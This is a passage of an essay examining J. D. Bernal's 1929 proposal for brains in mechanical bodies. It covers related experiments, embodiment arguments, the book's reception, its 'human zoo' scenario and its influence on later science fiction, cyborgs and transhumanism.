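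This supports Bernal's idea that a brain, even an adult animal's, can learn to use a borrowed pathway. It does not show whether infrared ever stopped feeling like touch, since the rats would have behaved the same way if they had merely learned what an odd tingle in the whiskers meant. In 2025 a team in China demonstrated a much simpler method that requires no surgery. They made contact lenses containing particles that turn near-infrared light into visible light, which let wearers see flashing infrared signals.

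Researchers have also tested extra limbs. In 2018 Christian Penaloza and Shuichi Nishio, in Japan, asked fifteen people to balance a ball on a board with both hands while using brain signals, recorded through the scalp, to make a robotic arm grasp a bottle. Eight of them could do both well. A third thumb designed by Dani Clode at Cambridge does not use recorded brain signals. It straps to the hand, and the wearer moves it by pressing with the toes. When Clode and colleagues offered it to 596 visitors to a public exhibition, 98 per cent could use it to move objects within a minute. Like the contact lenses, it supports the objection that tools outside the body would do as well. But controlling it occupies the toes, and Bernal wanted more channels of control than a body has.

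### From one brain to another

Experiments have linked brains, but the links carry very little information. In 2013 Miguel Pais-Vieira, Nicolelis and colleagues recorded from the brain of a rat as it chose between two levers, and used the recording to stimulate the brain of a second rat facing the same choice. The second rat chose correctly up to 70 per cent of the time. If the two levers were equally likely to be right, a perfect link would have carried one bit per trial, and 70 per cent accuracy amounts to about 0.12 bits.

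The following year Carles Grau and colleagues sent a greeting from a person in India to people in France. The sender imagined moving either the hands or the feet to signal a one or a zero. In France, a magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head produced a flash of light for one value and no flash for the other. The greeting had four letters of five bits each, and the team sent these 20 bits seven times to guard against errors, at about two bits a minute. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour in general proceeds at ten bits a second. At that rate, ordinary speech is some three hundred times faster than the team's transmission.

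In a 2019 experiment at the University of Washington, two people advised a third on whether to rotate a falling block in a video game. Five groups of three made this single yes-or-no choice correctly 81 per cent of the time. The receivers, like those in France, saw flashes and had to know what they meant. The link carried coded signals, as a telegraph does, and did not transmit feelings or memories. A faster version would still not provide the kind of connection that Bernal's compound mind needs.

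### Is the brain enough?

Bernal gave the brain senses and limbs because he thought losing all communication with the world was as good as death. Only "a Brahmin philosopher", he wrote, would care to live as an isolated brain. He thought of the blood, though, only as a way to deliver supplies, so it just had to be fresh and "correctly prescribed".

Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, explain why nobody could write that prescription. They examine what a vat would have to do in the philosophers' thought experiment about a brain kept in a vat and wired to a computer that supplies the signals a body would send. When part of the brain becomes more active, that exact part needs more blood immediately. The brain can also raise the level of sugar in the blood, which it uses as fuel, by making the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline and by holding back insulin from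 the pancreas. The blood it needs therefore depends on what it is doing from moment to moment, and the brain and its blood supply have to regulate each other.

Cosmelli and Thompson extend the argument from survival to consciousness. They draw on the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp, who trace the basic sense of self to the way the brain regulates the body and constantly monitors its state. Perception also depends on a loop, since the signals in the optic nerve have to change to match every eye movement. Any vat that did all this would be "a surrogate body", able to regulate itself and act on the world. They suggest that consciousness belongs to that whole system, of which the brain is only a part.

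The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Hanna quotes in *Minding the Body*, replies that if conscious experience depends on processing too fast for the body's signals to keep up with, the body can drive the process without being part of it. Other equipment could then presumably drive it instead. Cosmelli and Thompson doubt that anyone can yet make this distinction. When every change in the brain alters the body and vice versa, there is no clear test for which of them merely supports consciousness.

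Bernal does not need to settle this, because both positions allow for a good enough substitute for the body and disagree only about how much it has to do. His cylinder already does a good deal. The brain's own arteries can widen where tissue is active, and its nerves still run to the limbs and to the machinery that supplies its blood. The obvious gap is that nothing in Bernal's account replaces the glands by releasing cortisol or insulin when the brain needs it, so a builder would have to add that.

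White's monkeys are some evidence that a substitute body can work. The heads woke up although no nerves joined them to their new bodies, so being awake does not seem to require nerve signals from the trunk, at least for a day. But each new body was alive and complete, with glands whose hormones could reach the head through the blood. The monkeys could also chew, but that does not show whether their sense of self was intact.

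### Operating first and finding out later

Bernal himself warned in "Synthesis" that altering the body might wreck the organism, but he expected surgeons to go ahead before anyone understood the effects on the mind. He thought that changes in both evolution and history had always met an immediate need first and produced side effects later. He predicted that "very sane reactionaries" would advise people to stay as they were, but that the consequences of what everyone had already done would sweep the reactionaries along too.

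This is a believable forecast of how people behave, but it is a poor reason for going ahead because the operation, unlike most experiments, can't be reversed. A patient who dislikes the cylinder has no body to go back to, whereas a neural interface can be switched off.

Bernal also guessed that the sexual instincts would change beyond recognition but not disappear, because he assumed a "principle of psychological conservation". Some of their force would go into research and much more into art. This is Freud's idea of sublimation, the redirection of a blocked desire into another activity, and Bernal hoped people might learn to control the process consciously. He did not consider hormones. A brain without ovaries or testes would get sex hormones only if someone added them to the blood. People who lose those glands often lose much of their sexual desire, and there is no sign that it goes into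 art instead.

His guess about emotion fits the design better. He expected mechanized people to choose whichever mood suited their work. Hormones and drugs in the blood affect mood, so anyone who controlled the supply would already have some of this power. Bernal thought it would be "excessively dangerous" for people as they are now, and that most of them would probably settle for a life of more or less ecstatic happiness. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. When the electrode was in certain places, the rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour.

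Bernal answered that people would probably have learned by then not to treat happiness as the purpose of living. He gave no reason to expect them to learn this in time, and by his own account the surgery would go ahead even if they had not.

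## How was the proposal received, and what is its place in the history of cyborgs?

The historian Patrick McCray reports in *Worldly Devils* that London's *Daily Herald* announced Bernal's predictions in February 1929 under the headlines "NO MORE SEX!" and "MEN WITH EARS UNDER LUNGS". Neither headline matches the book. Bernal allowed people at least sixty years of love-making before the operation, and in his design the ears stay beside the brain while the lungs are outside the case.

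The Spectator's critic was more respectful. In *The Secret of the Atom* (1929), a review of several science books, the critic called Bernal's "a brilliant little book" but suspected that Bernal was not entirely serious. The critic found the brain in an artificial body less convincing than the Grand Lunar, the huge-brained ruler of the Moon in H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* (1901). Six months later, in The Spectator's *Lord Birkenhead as Prophet* (1930), a reviewer cited Haldane and Bernal as examples of men whose forecasts were worth having because they knew the science at first hand. Another review in The Spectator (1936) ranked Bernal's "constructive imagination" with Wells's.

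*The Man of the Future*, a review in New Zealand's *Taranaki Daily News* of 21 December 1929, raised the hardest questions. The reviewer complained that Bernal had failed to distinguish the brain from the personality, and that the methods of observational science gave him no way to do so. The reviewer also asked whether the scientist, as a man, wanted this future, whether anyone wanted it "more than the old heaven and the old earth", and, if people did not, what use there was in a science that failed to make them masters of their fate.

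The complaint about personality is fair. Bernal assumed that preserving the brain would preserve the person, but the brain depends on the rest of the body, which makes this less certain than he thought. He had considered more carefully whether anyone would want the change.

### Who would want it?

In "The Devil", his chapter on psychology, Bernal wrote that readers might already feel distaste at the bodily changes, and added, "I have felt it myself in imagining them." He did not think this distaste was decisive, because desires change over time. Primates developed intelligence to get what they wanted as the world grew harder to live in. Now that hunger and sex could soon be satisfied, Bernal thought, people might come to "live to think instead of thinking to live".

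Bernal did not claim to know that they would. If psychologists found that ordinary pleasures could absorb all the energy that now goes into science and art, humanity might settle down for good to eating, friendship, dancing and singing. He leaned towards a happier possibility, that people freed from inner conflict would live lives both fully human and fully intellectual. But he ends the book by asking whether people who see where their powers lead will turn away or come to want it.

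The *Taranaki* reviewer thought Bernal had escaped the difficulty only by assuming that future people would learn to desire his "grim handiwork". This is a little unfair, since Bernal left the matter open, but there is a weakness here. If people change until they like the result, they will approve of it whatever it is, so their approval gives the rest of us no reason to follow them. Bernal came close to conceding this when he wrote that each person must follow his own desires and accept that "his opponent may be as right as himself".

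Bernal was more interested in whether the distaste would be strong enough to stop the change. He argued that people react more violently the faster their surroundings change. But the same changes give power to those who bring them about, and so far the "mechanists" had always won. A severe crisis in industrial civilization might reverse that, and he thought one could be closer than people supposed.

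### The human zoo

Bernal also considered that neither side might win and that humanity might divide into two kinds, one altered and one not, which he called dimorphism. He pointed out that evolution seldom transforms a whole population, and that "more fish remain in the sea than ever came out of it". Earlier aristocracies had never split the species because they differed only superficially from everyone else, who either overthrew them or caught up. An altered body would be a much more effective barrier.

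The altered group would be scientists and "those who thought like them", perhaps ten per cent of the world's population. Bernal saw an advantage in leaving everyone else unaltered, since trying to change all of humanity would meet fierce resistance. The majority would have peace and plenty, and discoveries in psychology and physiology would let the scientists who governed them maintain "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". By the time the majority noticed that something terrifying had happened, they would be unable to stop it.

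Bernal also considered what would happen if one world proved too small for both altered and unaltered humans. The better organized beings would then have to "reduce the numbers of the others" in self-defence. More conveniently, the altered humans could move into space and leave the Earth to the old humanity. The Earth might then become "a human zoo" managed so cleverly that its inhabitants would not know they were being observed and experimented on.

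Bernal wrote that this prospect should please both the scientists, who would gain knowledge, and the humanists, who would have the good life on Earth. But he admitted that it somehow fails to satisfy, because people want the future to be mysterious and a probable one disappoints them. He did not mention the deception. The people in the zoo are content only because nobody has told them where they are, and many would surely object if they found out.

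Bernal saw two obstacles to a split between scientists and the rest of humanity. First, scientists needed other people. Laboratories were coming to resemble factories, with large staffs of routine workers, and theoretical science needed more first-class minds than a closed caste could supply. Until someone could tell from an infant or an egg cell who would be a genius, science would have to recruit from a widely educated public. Second, scientists resembled everyone else in all but their work, and their loyalty to other people would make the idea of abandoning most of humanity shocking to them.

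Bernal expected both obstacles to weaken. Scientific institutions would control large funds and might become almost independent states. In a Soviet state that no longer feared attack, these institutions would gradually become the government, and scientists would come to identify with the progress of science more than with a class, a nation or humanity.

Bernal gave his whole scheme "about an even chance", mainly on the basis of this account of science and society. He set no date and did no calculation. The scheme requires victories over all three of his enemies. If these were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of nearly 80 per cent to give the scheme a 50 per cent chance. Bernal thought progress in one field would help in the others, which would raise the overall chance. But he also thought psychology, on which the third victory depends, was in hardly better shape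 than physics had been in Aristotle's time. His estimate is best read as a statement that he meant the scheme seriously.

In *Red Scientist*, Hilary and Steven Rose (2017) criticize the faith in scientists behind Bernal's proposal. They trace it to a tradition in English socialism, shared by Shaw and Wells, that relied on exceptionally talented people to plan a better world. The Roses say that radical thinkers of their own day see scientists as a divided group, ranging from elite managers to casual research workers. If so, Bernal's ten per cent would have trouble acting as a single class, let alone becoming a single species.

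The Roses also object to a future of "disembodied intelligences". They find it ironic that Bernal and his literary executors held back much of the material on his private life from the archives for fifty years, so that the public record shows a man with a mind and no sexual life, like the mechanized man he imagined. Although "disembodied" is too strong a word for a being with limbs and a dozen senses, the mechanized man does give up love-making.

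Bernal's politics later moved away from rule by a scientific tenth. Rose and Rose quote a 1952 pamphlet, *Marx and Science*, in which he wanted science to become "the property of the whole people" and most scientists to come from working families. In 1929 he had called recruiting scientists widely the surest way to prevent a split in humanity.

### Was Bernal first?

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke thought Bernal was probably the first to suggest that machines "may combine with us", an idea that many people found even more horrifying than replacement by machines. Clarke discussed it in the 1963 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, in a passage that Jim Fehlinger (2001) quotes in *Re: JD Bernal*. He also wondered whether the distinguished scientist ever remembered his "youthful indiscretion". Bernal did, and in 1968 he wrote that he had a great attachment to the book, *The World,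 the Flesh and the Devil*.

Clarke's guess about who first imagined such a combination is wrong. The literary historian Max Saunders, in *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931*, points to "The Machine Man of Ardathia", a Francis Flagg story published in the American magazine *Amazing Stories* in November 1927. The Ardathians grow from synthetic cells, and mechanics build tubes and devices into them as embryos. They live for 1,500 years in unbreakable transparent cases and use rays as limbs.

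The general idea is older than Bernal's proposal. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) go back to Samuel Butler, who described machines as extensions of the human body in an 1865 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. Bernal makes much the same point in his remarks about the ape-ancestor's stone and the modern person's spectacles. In a related book chapter, *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, Taylor and Dorin write that Butler and Wells had both explored the replacement of body parts before Bernal.

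Philip Ball (2019), in *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild*, calls Bernal's ideas "clearly indebted" to the science fiction of the time and cites Flagg, but he gives no evidence that Bernal had read Flagg's story. Haldane's influence on both writers could also explain part of the likeness. Flagg's story includes an earlier species reared in "ectogenic incubators", which Saunders takes as a sign that Flagg knew Haldane's work. Bernal acknowledged that he took his ectogenetic factory from Haldane.

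Bernal's originality lies in the detail of his design and in presenting it as a prediction. Flagg's Ardathians start life in their cases, whereas Bernal started with an ordinary adult whose body had failed and worked out the steps from there to the cylinder. Although he called the account a fable, he based it on the physiology of his day and set it within an explicit method of forecasting. It therefore gives a physiologist much more to criticize than Flagg's Ardathians do.

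### Influence and resemblance

Many later works contain ideas similar to those in Bernal's book, but the similarity is weak evidence that their writers had read it. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Bernal, J D*, writers used the book's models of the future for decades, some without knowing that it existed. Writers who did acknowledge a debt often credited Bernal's chapter on space.

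Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* describes the Fourth Men, enormous brains that live in towers forty feet across, depend on pumps for their blood and enslave the earlier humans who made them. Ball says the novel came out in the same year as Bernal's book, but it appeared a year later, in 1930, so Stapledon could have read Bernal first. However, nothing shows that he took the idea of the brains from Bernal, and both men could have drawn on Wells's Grand Lunar. Historians cite Stapledon's acknowledgement in the preface to a later novel, *Star Maker* (1937), where he thanks Bernal's "fascinating little book" for "certain ideas about artificial planets" but does not mention brains.

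The physicist Freeman Dyson took up the same line of thought. *Life Without Space* quotes him admitting that he got the idea of an artificial biosphere from Stapledon. He also made Bernal's book the subject of the Bernal Lecture at Birkbeck College, London, in May 1972. In the text, which Michael McNeil later posted online, Dyson calls his ideas "deeply influenced" by Bernal. He agreed that humanity might split in two, and argued that only dispersal through space would let this happen without intolerable strife.

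But Dyson wanted to alter other living things to make space fit for people, whereas Bernal had wanted to pare down the human body so that people could live in space. Dyson summed up "The Flesh" in a sentence, as the replacement of failing organs until people become "an intimate symbiosis of brain and machine", and then said that molecular biology had changed the outlook decisively since 1929. He imagined microbes that would refine oil, organisms that would mine the sea, and, as McCray recounts in *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists*, great trees engineered to grow on comets. He was wary of altering human genes and saw strong arguments for a hundred-year moratorium.

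"The Flesh" may have influenced the novelist Bruce Sterling more clearly. In his introduction to *Schismatrix Plus* (1996), which Saunders cites, Sterling acknowledges the influence of Bernal's book and calls it "a stellar masterpiece of cosmic speculation". Sterling's stories set Mechanists, who extend their bodies with machinery, against Shapers, who alter their genes. Bernal compared the same two methods when he argued against Haldane, and he used the word "mechanists" for one side in the quarrel over the future.

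Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" in 1960 for a being that combines living and artificial parts in one working system. They were thinking about astronauts, and argued that adapting the body to space made more sense than carrying an earthly environment along. Bernal had used a similar argument for the mechanized man, but the word has no known connection with him. Saunders, who discusses both Bernal's book and the word, reports no sign that Clynes and Kline had read him. Their cyborg also differs from Bernal's mechanized man in keeping its body, which drugs and devices regulate.

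Bernal only later became known as a forerunner of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to take people beyond present human limits. Ball describes his speculations as part of the movement's intellectual heritage, and transhumanists have certainly read him. Fehlinger was replying to someone who had shared a link to the book on the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group. "The Flesh" also appears in *Digital Rapture: The Singularity Anthology*, according to Author Wars' *The Flesh*. But transhumanists have not generally adopted Bernal's politics. Ball notes that they tend towards liberal and even libertarian beliefs, whereas Bernal expected a scientific corporation to become powerful enough for his purposes only after a "complete proletarian dictatorship".

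### Machines that think

Clarke discussed Bernal in a chapter called "The Obsolescence of Man", alongside the idea that machines might replace people altogether. Bernal does not raise that possibility in "The Flesh". Saunders goes further and says that even Bernal did not imagine that anything but a human brain might ever produce thoughts.

Someone in Bernal's position could have imagined a human brain in a mechanical body. A year earlier, in another volume of the same series, *Automaton, or the Future of the Mechanical Man*, H. Stafford Hatfield had observed that machines already had limbs and senses far better than ours. He wrote that "the mechanical brain, the link between instrument and tool" still had to be developed, and Bernal proposed using a human brain as that link.

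However, Saunders's claim is too strong if taken literally. Bernal expected synthetic parts to eventually replace all the natural brain cells, and the resulting being would still think without a human brain. Saunders himself acknowledges that Bernal predicted some transfer of human intelligence to machines.

A narrower version of the claim is true, since every mind in "The Flesh" descends from a human one. Artificial life remains "ancillary to human activity", and people let it evolve freely only in experiments. But Bernal's premises support a conclusion he did not draw. If synthetic cells can keep a person thinking after they have replaced the natural ones, it is hard to see why the same cells, assembled from scratch, should not think as well.

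Taylor and Dorin place Bernal among the writers who saw humans and machines evolving together, and find his vision more symbiotic than those of E. M. Forster or Karel Čapek, in which machines ruin people or rise against them. They also connect him with a fear in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), that people who rely on machines will degenerate until their bodies are only rudimentary. Bernal advocated the reduction of the body that Butler feared. But "evolving together" describes Bernal's vision only loosely, because the machinery attached to the brains he imagined has no aims or development of its own. Taylor and Dorin also say he thought people could control the reproduction of machines only by giving up technology, which is hard to reconcile with his plan to control artificial life.

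In the new foreword he wrote in 1968, Bernal gave the electronic computer part of one sentence, pairing it with the laser as a triumph of physics and noting its use in "all guidance and communications systems". He did not connect it with the mechanized man or with thinking, although researchers had been working on artificial intelligence under that name for more than a decade and Haldane had published an essay called "Machines That Think" in 1940.

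Saunders compares Bernal's wireless sense with Elon Musk's Neuralink project. In July 2019 Musk announced that the company aimed to put a chip in the brain that would send radio signals to a receiver behind the ear, which would pass them to a computer. The wireless link is much like the one Bernal described, but he expected it to connect people to each other rather than to a computer.
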